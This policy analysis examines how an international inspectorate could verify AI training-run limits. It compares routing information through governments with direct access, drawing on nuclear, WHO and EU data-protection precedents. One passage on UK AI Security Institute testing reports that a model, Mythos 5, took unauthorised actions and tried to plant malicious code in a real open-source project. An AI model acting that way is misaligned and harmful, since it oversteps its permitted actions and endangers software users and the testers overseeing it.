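Mark Daley, a Canadian professor of AI, doubts that better instruments will necessarily make an agreement easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), his article for the security website War on the Rocks, begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish earthquakes from underground explosions. Inspectors might have been able to, but they could also have spied. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

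Daley's argument about AI builds on this conflict. To check the size of a training run, an inspectorate might collect data on chip numbers, network traffic and outages. Analysts could use the same data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Better AI would help them infer more, including from data collected years earlier. The inspected state would respond by releasing less, which would leave its rival less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying. He concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

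The argument is convincing for systems that send detailed data abroad but weaker for systems that send only answers. If one in a thousand of Corvane's records were false, increasing the checks from 300 to 3,000 would raise the inspectorate's chance of catching a false one from 26% to 95%. The inspectorate would learn only whether the additional results matched. The danger would move to the trusted facility, which would handle ten times as much of Corvane's code and data.

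Totals are harder to protect, because the inspectorate needs to know how many chip-hours Corvane used, and a sudden drop in an hourly total would reveal an outage. Monthly totals would hide most outages but would also hide a violation for up to a month, so Daley's trade-off looks unavoidable here.

Some of the exposure would happen even without an agreement, because intelligence agencies will apply better AI to satellite images, job advertisements and trade records anyway. The relevant exposure is what the inspectorate's own data add, which may be small for a large data centre that rivals already watch. Daley accepts that an agreement cannot control what agencies infer from other sources, but he does not show how much exposure cooperative monitoring would add.

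His own remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspectorate's tools should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the tools collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that the approach would work for a whole system facing a hostile state. He also points to scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Their work preceded political agreement, so technical progress doesn't always set off the cycle he fears. He wants much shorter rounds of joint testing for AI.

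Fear of leaks also affects the choice of route. A government will be reluctant to let a device send encrypted messages abroad when it cannot tell what they contain. Corvane's records could be sent signed but unencrypted, so that officials could read them but not alter them undetected. Corvane would then have to accept that its own government saw everything the inspectorate saw.

### What the technology leaves to the route

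American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China would have little reason to trust security features they built. The United States would have just as little reason to trust Chinese equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest using monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. Each side could, for example, pick units at random from the same batch, take some apart and install the others. Technicians would still need to enter the data centre for installation and repairs, so the home state would have to consent at least once.

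The trusted facility for repeated work also needs a location and staff. The Lowy Institute article argues that countries without leading AI developers would make better verifiers because they have no national champion to protect and no advanced programme that could benefit from stolen methods. It proposes Australia as a contributor, but acknowledges that Australia's alliance with the United States makes it unlikely to seem neutral to Beijing.

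An alarm makes the need for entry more urgent. A broken chain of records might mean cheating, a software fault or a cut cable, and inspectors have to visit to find out which. If every visit needs the government's approval, the inspectorate may know that something is wrong and be unable to find out what. Daley wants a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious results, because an inspectorate can no longer prevent a forbidden run once the firm has trained and copied the model. Some devices could also switch chips off automatically. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action, which would require states to agree on those parties in advance.

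Undeclared sites are probably the largest gap, because meters can't be installed at sites nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how well existing methods could find hidden data centres of different sizes. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need large cooling plants. This estimate rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The researchers cannot rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

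Ten thousand chips as productive as Corvane's would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. Some proposals set a much lower limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 such chips could reach in less than 12 days.

The more promising approach is to track the chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, because only a handful of firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think others could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracking every new chip would stop that number from growing, but the inspectorate would still have to find the missing chips through sales records,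 intelligence and people willing to talk. A government could help with this work or obstruct it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

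## Whether governments withhold, delay or block what inspectors need

Signed records and sealed devices might one day let an inspectorate tell whether a government had altered or removed information before passing it on, but few of these tools are ready. For now, how much an inspectorate loses by working through governments depends on how often governments interfere and how easily anyone notices.

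Interference takes four forms. The table shows what each might look like if Corvane's home state wanted to hide something.

| Form | What the government might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave one of Corvane's data centres out of the national declaration | Satellite images, chip sales records or a whistleblower |
| Delay | Forward the start notification after the run has finished | The date on a copy that Corvane sent directly |
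| Alteration | Report 30,000 chips instead of 50,000 | An inspector's own count |
| Refusal | Turn inspectors away | The inspectorate knows at once |

A government that refuses inspectors' requests has to do so openly and take the blame. Leaving information out is much safer for a government that wants to cheat, because the inspectorate doesn't know what it hasn't received.

### Britain and the unreleased American models

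The only case so far involving advanced AI is that of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and its requests to American companies do not go through American officials. On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

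By then the US government had begun to decide who could see the newest models first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order under which companies would voluntarily give the US government a preview before any other trusted partner. Ten days after that order, the government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the ban took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. That same month, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*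 (2026).

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report from about a week later that Britain's Institute had not received the model, the first time it had not been given an Anthropic model before release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same report, says some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it but could not confirm this. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6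 Astra before its release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

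The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to a Reuters journalist. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit, The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together.

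Named officials have confirmed that the Institute did not have Mythos 5.1 in September and that it was testing new models in October. The accounts of the request, the reason for it and its withdrawal all come from unnamed people. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access more widely. Narayan did not list every model that the Institute was testing.

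Nobody has shown publicly that the White House caused Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, although LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states this as fact. Ticong (2026) casts doubt on it in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noting that the Institute tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though it was also restricted to American organisations. In those tests, the Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and in one case tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. It may have had its own reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1, though it said at the launch that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. An American request seems the more likely explanation, perhaps alongside the company's own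 caution.

If the American official's description is accurate, the policy was a delay, since Britain would receive each model after the US review. But a delay of a few weeks would have much the same effect on the Institute's work as a refusal because, as Ticong notes, a tester who arrives after the launch has missed the period in which the company can still change its safeguards.

The public learned of all this because officials talked to journalists. The British government had told Parliament in January that it gave no running commentary on which models the Institute was testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policy protects companies, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a test was blocked or never requested. An international inspectorate could avoid this by publishing how many of its requests were overdue in each country, without naming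 the models.

The Institute's direct access did not prevent the block. That access depended on the companies' consent, and the companies had strong reasons to do what their own government asked. A right written into American law would have been harder to ignore, because OpenAI could have told the White House that it had a legal duty to share the model. The government could still have issued an export order like the one in June, which would have overridden the inspectorate's right unless American law made an exception for inspectors.

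The comparison with an inspectorate is limited, because the Institute belongs to one foreign government and the United States had promised it nothing. A government could also plausibly want to check a model that is good at breaking into computers at home before anyone sends it abroad. Under an international agreement, the United States would have a duty to let inspectors work, and other members could raise any obstruction as a breach. The episode suggests that a home state can interfere with outsiders' access to its firms within weeks, and will do so for reasons that seem sensible to it. It is little evidence of how often a state would break a promise. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

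### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. The next month it gave the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material, which included about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods on a single occasion in 1990.

The Agency's inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and sent the dust for analysis. Plutonium-241, one of the forms of plutonium in used reactor fuel, slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it has changed after about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. If *t* is the number of years since separation, then roughly

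americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single separation should have one age, but the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had shown inspectors. Some plutonium was therefore missing from North Korea's declaration, though the samples could not show whether it amounted to grams or kilograms.

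American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant that looked like nuclear waste stores, and inspecting them might have settled the question. North Korea had not declared the sites and said they were military. In February 1993 the Agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. The Board of Governors gave the country a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

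North Korea falsified its plutonium figure, omitted the waste sites and then refused entry, within about ten months. The Agency's inspectors had already been inside the plant, and the samples they took there exposed the false figure. Another government's intelligence pointed to the hidden sites. A right to deal with the plant directly would probably not have helped after the refusal, because the government ran the plant and there was no separate operator that might have wanted to cooperate. A private AI developer could, at least in principle, disagree with its government.

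Dust at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site still held evidence of work done two or three years earlier. AI inspectors would have no similar evidence of a finished training run, so they could not detect a false declaration about it unless someone had kept records that the government could not edit.

### Iran since July 2025

Iran has mainly refused access openly. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, and Iran has barred the Agency's inspectors from its facilities since July 2025, according to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, an Arabic-language report. Iran has since made exceptions for the Bushehr power station. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities.

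In June 2026 the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors would eventually reach Iran's enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). By September Iran was telling the Agency that normal inspections under continuing attack were "materially impracticable", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October Grossi told the Council that Iran should grant access immediately and was legally obliged to do so (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

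Inspectors visited Bushehr in September but had visited no other Iranian site by November, when the Agency issued its next report. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material. The Agency's last estimate of Iran's most sensitive stock, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. By the Agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

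Iran has also never let inspectors visit the new enrichment plant it declared at Isfahan in June 2025. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

Iran and the Agency have both announced that Iran is refusing access, but nobody outside Iran can tell why. Two wars have hit the places that inspectors want to see, and the Agency calls the situation unprecedented. However, a government moving its uranium to a secret location could also cite the attacks as its reason. The Agency has asked for small technical steps that might make visits possible, with little result so far.

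Direct access would not have helped here either, because the Agency already had a legal right to enter, and the Iranian state runs the plants and controls the roads to them. The case suggests that an AI agreement would need to specify from the start what inspectors still receive during a suspension, such as hourly readings from devices already in place, and when the government must let them back in. A government could suspend inspections after a cyberattack on a data centre, for example, and might have good reason to.

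### What China told the World Health Organization

Governments also report disease outbreaks, but the World Health Organization (WHO) can bypass them. It once acted mainly on official government reports, and China reported the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 months late. Governments then rewrote the rules. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007, require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency.

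Article 9 lets WHO use other sources, such as news reports, doctors or laboratories. It must then consult the government concerned and ask it to verify the report, and Article 10 gives the government 24 hours for a first reply. If the government turns down an offer of help and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states. WHO has no right to send anyone into the country.

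On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's monitoring system picked up the same cluster from ProMED, an online network that circulates outbreak reports. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received details of 44 patients on 3 January, later than the rules allow. WHO informed its other members on 5 January. The unofficial route let WHO learn of the outbreak before any Chinese official notified it, and China had to respond.

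Information sharing got worse in the following weeks. An Associated Press investigation published in June 2020, based partly on recordings of internal WHO meetings, found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. WHO officials complained privately that they lacked detailed patient data, while WHO praised China in public. A team in Shanghai published a genome on 11 January 2020 without waiting for the authorities, who closed its laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Chinese government maintains that it shared information openly and promptly.

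Most of this was delay, though some patient data was also left out. Open sources revealed the outbreak, and leaked recordings showed how little WHO had received afterwards. Direct contact with laboratories might well have produced the genome sooner, since at least one team wanted to publish it. That team's treatment also shows the risk people take when they bypass their own government. A right for firms or their staff to write directly to an inspectorate is much less useful if their home state can punish them for using it.

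An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response for WHO recommended in 2021 that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and visit sites at short notice. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 without giving WHO a right of entry.

An AI agreement could easily copy Article 9. The inspectorate could then act on a cloud company's tip or a customer's complaint about a rogue agent, and the home state would have a day to respond. The panel's criticism suggests one change, which is to let the inspectorate warn other members while it waits for the answer.

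### Ireland and the technology companies

The European Union is a milder case, in which nobody hid anything. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cross-border cases against Meta, Google, TikTok and several other firms because their main European bases are in Ireland.

The other regulators complained about both speed and leniency. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, an advocacy group critical of the regulator, counted 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland as unresolved. In December 2020 Ireland had proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. After other regulators objected, the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In July 2022 Ireland proposed to stop Meta from sending Europeans' Facebook data to the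 United States, but not to fine it. The others insisted on a fine, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion. The case went back to a 2013 complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, although two rounds at the EU's Court of Justice account for much of the ten years.

Other regulators could object because the law requires the lead authority, in this case Ireland's, to send them its draft decision. They have four weeks to respond. If the disagreement remains, a board of all the national regulators settles it by vote. In an urgent case, another regulator can impose its own measures for up to three months, as Norway did against Meta in 2023.

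The problems here were delay and dilution, and a regulator with direct powers over the companies would not have had to wait for Ireland. But the system partly corrected itself. Ireland has imposed roughly €4 billion in fines under the regulation since 2018, more than any other country, and its officials argue that decisions must be thorough enough to survive appeals in the Irish courts. In 2025 the EU kept the lead regulator but added deadlines, normally 15 months for a draft decision, which will apply from 2027.

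The shared draft is the part that would be useful for AI. If national authorities had to show their findings about a firm to the inspectorate and to each other before closing a case, a lenient authority would be easier to spot. This works when everyone can see the evidence being judged, so it would not have helped the Agency in North Korea, where the government controlled the evidence.

### How often it happens, and who finds out

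These cases are famous because something went wrong. The IAEA's Board has formally found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements, against about 190 that now have one. The way each case came to light matters more than the total:

| State | Year of the finding | What first exposed the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Its own new government, after the revolution |
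| North Korea | 1993 | The Agency's samples |
| Libya | 2004 | Its own admission, after talks with Britain and the United States |
| Iran (and again in 2025) | 2005 | An exiled opposition group, which named hidden sites in 2002 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor in 2007 |

Ordinary inspections exposed one of the six cases. The governments of Iraq, Iran and Syria left whole sites out of their declarations, so a direct right to visit every declared plant would not have led inspectors to them. Better access to known firms does little to reveal what has been left out, whether inspectors go to the firms directly or through governments. Intelligence, exiles, chip records and whistleblowers are more useful for that.

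The figure of six in 190 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the 190 states have little nuclear activity to hide and the count leaves out undiscovered breaches. Only a handful of states have leading AI developers, so an inspectorate could learn very little from a rate across all members about the states it most needs to watch.

Still, many late or faulty reports have innocent causes. By late 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 countries had told WHO that they had the basic surveillance systems that the health regulations require. Chemical weapons inspectors have the same problem with member states that have never named an airport for them to use. An AI inspectorate would need to tell slow offices from dishonest ones, and the pattern of delays might help. An overworked national authority will probably be late with everything. If notifications about small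 training runs arrive on time but those about a national champion's largest runs arrive a month late, poor staffing is an unlikely explanation.

Willing governments also give inspectors information and access that inspectors could not get on their own. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and had to declare all its nuclear material. As with North Korea, the Agency found an apparent gap in the accounts, this time in enriched uranium. South Africa handed over years of operating records and, after admitting in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, let inspectors go anywhere they asked. The Agency concluded that the accounts were reasonable. In 2004 South Korea's first declaration under the Additional Protocol prompted it to tell the Agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in undeclared experiments four years earlier.

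A government that wants to stop inspectors can usually do so. North Korea expelled the Agency's staff at the end of 2002. For years, China kept American regulators from seeing the files of Chinese audit firms whose clients sold shares in New York. The US government can also act quickly. A member of the House of Lords said that its June order gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes.

A direct right of contact would change how a government could keep information from inspectors. In September the White House apparently only had to ask the companies, and the public learned of it three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched. If the companies had been legally required to give the information to an inspectorate, the White House would have been asking them to break the law. The government would have needed a formal order, and the inspectorate would have noticed the missing report on the day it was due.

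## Whether state-routed checks can keep up with AI training runs

An inspectorate can take an overdue report as a sign that something may be wrong, but this helps only if there is still time to act. Even an honest government needs time to check a firm's papers and pass them on. A month's delay would hardly matter for a year-long training run, but a five-day run would be over before the inspectorate could stop it.

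### How long the runs last

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. They then adapt it to particular uses in post-training, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so this stage has no fixed end.

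The best public figures for the main run come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. Its list of training times includes six models that took more than 10^25 FLOP, and all six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 89 days. xAI used about nine times as much computation for Grok 3 but took only 90 days, mainly because it had far more chips. A run that uses more chips also reaches any fixed compute threshold sooner, which leaves inspectors less time.

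A separate analysis by Epoch AI, based on 38 of the largest language models, found that training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Much of that growth probably came early, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020 and the six largest runs show no clear increase between 2023 and 2025. Epoch also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. If the trend continues, the largest runs would reach that limit around 2027, though they could reach it any time from 2025 to 2029.

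Epoch AI's list ends in July 2025, so training times for 2026 models are mostly guesswork. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, its largest run so far. A commentator's web page, *GPT 6*, dates Astra's pre-training to roughly January to July 2026 but gives no source. If training times grew by a factor of 1.4 each year after Grok 3, the largest runs would take a little over five months by late 2026. Three to six months seems a reasonable range, but there is little evidence to narrow it.

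Reinforcement learning can be much shorter than the main training run. The best records come from developers who publish their methods in full. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 chips took about 56 days, with about 47 for the main run and nine for post-training. The final reinforcement learning took roughly five days, including at least one lost to technical faults. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as a new version.

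*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, reports that post-training its largest model took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the gaps between stages, so the whole process took longer.

Both models are small by the standards of the largest firms. Training them took roughly 1 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each word fragment of training data. That is at most about a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in the agreement that binds Corvane. The largest firms probably do far more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a "large frontier RL run" that the company paused and restarted on 28 August, but doesn't give its length.

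### What counts as detection in time

Nuclear inspectors call this problem timeliness, meaning that detection must come before the harm is done. The IAEA sets itself target times according to how much work stands between the material and a bomb:

- one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for plutonium and highly enriched uranium inside spent fuel
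- one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

These targets roughly follow the Agency's estimates of how long a state would need to make bomb parts: seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts almost three weeks before the next monthly check, so the Agency also relies on seals and cameras.

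An AI agreement would first have to settle what the harm is. If it bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, the harm happens when a run crosses that line. If it requires a safety test before training, the harm happens on the first day. If it only restricts release, inspectors have until the release. Whichever applies, a check is in time when

reporting delay + questions + inspection notice and travel + work on site + analysis < time from the start of the run to the harm

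Corvane's 50,000 chips pass 10^26 FLOP after about 23 days, and 100,000 of the same chips would pass it in less than 12. The first few weeks of a run therefore matter more than its total length, at least under an agreement that limits computation.

### A 60-day run under the chemical calendar

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets separate deadlines for declaring planned and past activities. They appear in the treaty's detailed rules, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists. For plants above the reporting threshold for Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals, the state must declare planned activities at least 60 days before the calendar year begins. It must declare any activity planned later at least five days before that activity starts. Declarations of past activities are due within 90 days of the end of the year.

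The rules for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1, leave more time. A state must declare its production plans for these chemicals 90 days before the year begins, and a new Schedule 1 facility 180 days before it starts work. Before a transfer, the two countries must each notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead.

Suppose Corvane starts a 60-day run on 2 January of a non-leap year. The run crosses 10^26 FLOP on 25 January and ends on 2 March. The table gives the latest date an inspectorate would hear of the run under different rules, if everyone used all the time allowed.

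| Rule | Latest date | State of the run by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty, planned activities | 2 November | Starts in 61 days |
| Chemical treaty, late addition to the plans | 28 December | Starts in five days |
| EU AI Act, if Corvane decides on the run on 2 January | 16 January | 14 days in |
| Nuclear rule for changes in stock, treating the crossing as the change | 2 March | On its last day |
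| Chemical treaty, past activities | 31 March of the following year | Ended 394 days earlier |

If the run appears only in the declaration of past activities, the inspectorate may learn of it almost 13 months after it ends. Corvane could complete six more runs of the same length on the same chips in the meantime. The inspectorate would learn of a run that finished in December within about four months, so a firm trying to delay discovery would gain the most time by starting in January.

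A run could be missing from the early declarations even if everyone reported honestly. The chemical treaty requires no forecasts for the national totals that cover small quantities, or for the other organic chemical plants that receive most of the OPCW's industrial inspections. If an AI agreement copied either practice, states would report many runs only after they had taken place. A firm might also plan a run below the threshold and then extend it because the results looked promising. Under the late-addition rule, the state would have to report the extension before the extra training began.

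The AI Act gives firms two weeks to give notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which it presumes a risk to the whole EU, and those two weeks can start before training does. A firm has to reserve its chips in advance, so it usually knows how large a run will be. If Corvane had made its decision on 1 December, its notice would have been due on 15 December, well before training started. The table's date of 16 January applies only if Corvane made its decision on the day training started.

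With 50,000 chips, a notice on 16 January would reach the Commission nine days before the run crossed 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it would arrive almost three days after. Under the chemical rule for late additions, notice goes through a government but still arrives earlier than under the EU rule, which has the firm write directly to its regulator. Deadlines counted from a decision or a threshold crossing are a poor fit for large clusters, whoever receives the notice.

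### The same notification by two routes

A fair test gives both routes the same deadline. Suppose everyone acts in good faith, Corvane sends a start notification on 2 January, and the inspectorate notices the same discrepancy in chip numbers as before. It asks about the chips, then inspects. The delays below are in calendar days and are assumptions, because no such inspectorate exists.

| Step | Direct | Through the national authority |
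|---|---|---|
| Notification reaches the inspectorate | 0 | 7 |
| Analysts read it and prepare a question | 3 | 3 |
| The question goes out and the answer returns | 2 | 6 |
| The inspectorate decides to inspect | 1 | 1 |
| Inspection notice and travel | 2 | 2 |
| Work on site | 4 | 4 |
| Analysts reach a preliminary finding | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **26** |

The inspectorate has a finding on 17 January if it goes directly to the firm, eight days before the run crosses the threshold, but not until 28 January if it goes through the national government, which is three days too late.

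The result depends on the assumptions. An official in a good office may need less than the assumed seven days to check and forward a form. If the national authority took two days, the finding would come on 23 January, just in time. But governments can also miss a legal deadline in an emergency, as China did over the Wuhan outbreak.

With 100,000 chips, the run would cross the threshold on 13 January, and both routes would fail. The direct route would still be 11 days faster, but the inspectorate would only learn sooner that it was too late. This is probably the most important limit on the speed argument for direct access. Bypassing the government saves a fixed number of days, while the time available shrinks as firms install more chips.

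### Which delays belong to the state

In this example, the national authority accounts for 11 of the 26 days. It spends seven days on the original notification and adds four to the exchange about the chips. Each further question would add another four days, so the gap between the routes grows when the firm's answers are unclear or the analysts are thorough.

Annual reporting causes a far longer delay, whichever route the reports take. If Corvane sent its declaration of past activities straight to the inspectorate but only once a year, the inspectorate would still wait up to 394 days to learn of the January run. People who criticise the chemical treaty's procedure as too slow for AI are often objecting to its reporting schedule, which an AI agreement could change while still routing declarations through governments.

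Inspection notice is also separate from the choice of route. The example assumes one day's notice and one day's travel. If an AI agreement gave firms the five days' notice that most chemical plants receive, both routes would take three days longer. The direct route would then finish on 20 January and the state-routed one on 31 January.

Visas are the state's responsibility on either route. If the home state took 14 days to issue them, even the direct route would finish on 31 January. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this in advance by requiring governments to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors. The OPCW can also charter its own aircraft, and the government must approve the flight plan at least three hours before take-off. Where governments comply, paperwork adds almost no time to an individual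 visit.

The treaty is slower with new sites, allowing the OPCW up to a year to make its first inspection of a newly declared Schedule 2 plant. An AI inspectorate couldn't wait that long, since firms often build new data centres specifically for their largest runs.

On-site work and analysis take ten days on either route, but real training records may take longer to check. During pre-training of its largest model, the K2-Horizon team returned to a much earlier saved copy 40 times, usually because of sudden jumps in the error rate, and repeated the training from there. Its records therefore contain stretches of training that did not contribute to the finished model. Inspectors who found similar records at Corvane would have to work out whether the extra training came from an ordinary fault or a second model.

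### Four ways to gain time

If Corvane notified the national authority and the inspectorate together, as in the mixed arrangement, the seven-day wait would disappear and the finding would come on 21 January. The gain is smaller if questions still go through the government, so the agreement should also let firms copy their answers to both bodies. The state-routed path would then take little longer than the direct one. This change is cheap and takes very little authority from the government. It does not help with a run on 100,000 chips, because it can at best match the direct route's 15 days.

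**Advance notice of planned runs.** Of the four, only this one could allow the whole check to finish before the run starts. If Corvane gave 30 days' notice, on 3 December, the slower route would produce a finding on 29 December. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips and whether the firm had completed the required test, but they would need to check again later to see whether the run followed the plan.

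Firms would object that plans change. The chemical treaty allows for this with its five-day rule, and it lets states declare Schedule 3 quantities in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Corvane could likewise give a range of computation and a two-week window for the start. The start date of a large run is commercially sensitive, though a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and the firm has usually committed the money long before the run begins. A cloud company could refuse to release the chips until it sees a receipt for the notice, as the UN's scientific advisers suggest, which would give firms a strong reason to file on time.

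This remedy does not suit reinforcement learning. Teams choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last one, and the Olmo team ran its post-training stages several times to find good settings. Requiring 30 days' notice for a five-day run would nearly halt that work. It would make more sense for the firm to register a model once, covering all its later training, and log each stage as it begins.

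Registering models would also close a loophole in thresholds that apply to each training run. The K2-Horizon team pre-trained its largest model in two phases of similar size, with different data. The second phase began from the first phase's model but restarted the count of training steps. Under a per-run threshold, a firm could report such phases as separate runs, roughly halving the figure for each. The AI Act avoids this by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model.

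**Standing inspectors.** Inspectors stationed at the largest data centres would need no notice, travel or visa for each visit, and they could ask an engineer about 10,000 unexpected chips the same day. Together with simultaneous copies, this could shorten the process in the example from 26 days to 12, if the question and answer took a single day. With 50,000 chips, the finding would come on 14 January, well in time. With 100,000, it would come a day late unless the inspectors worked faster than the table assumes.

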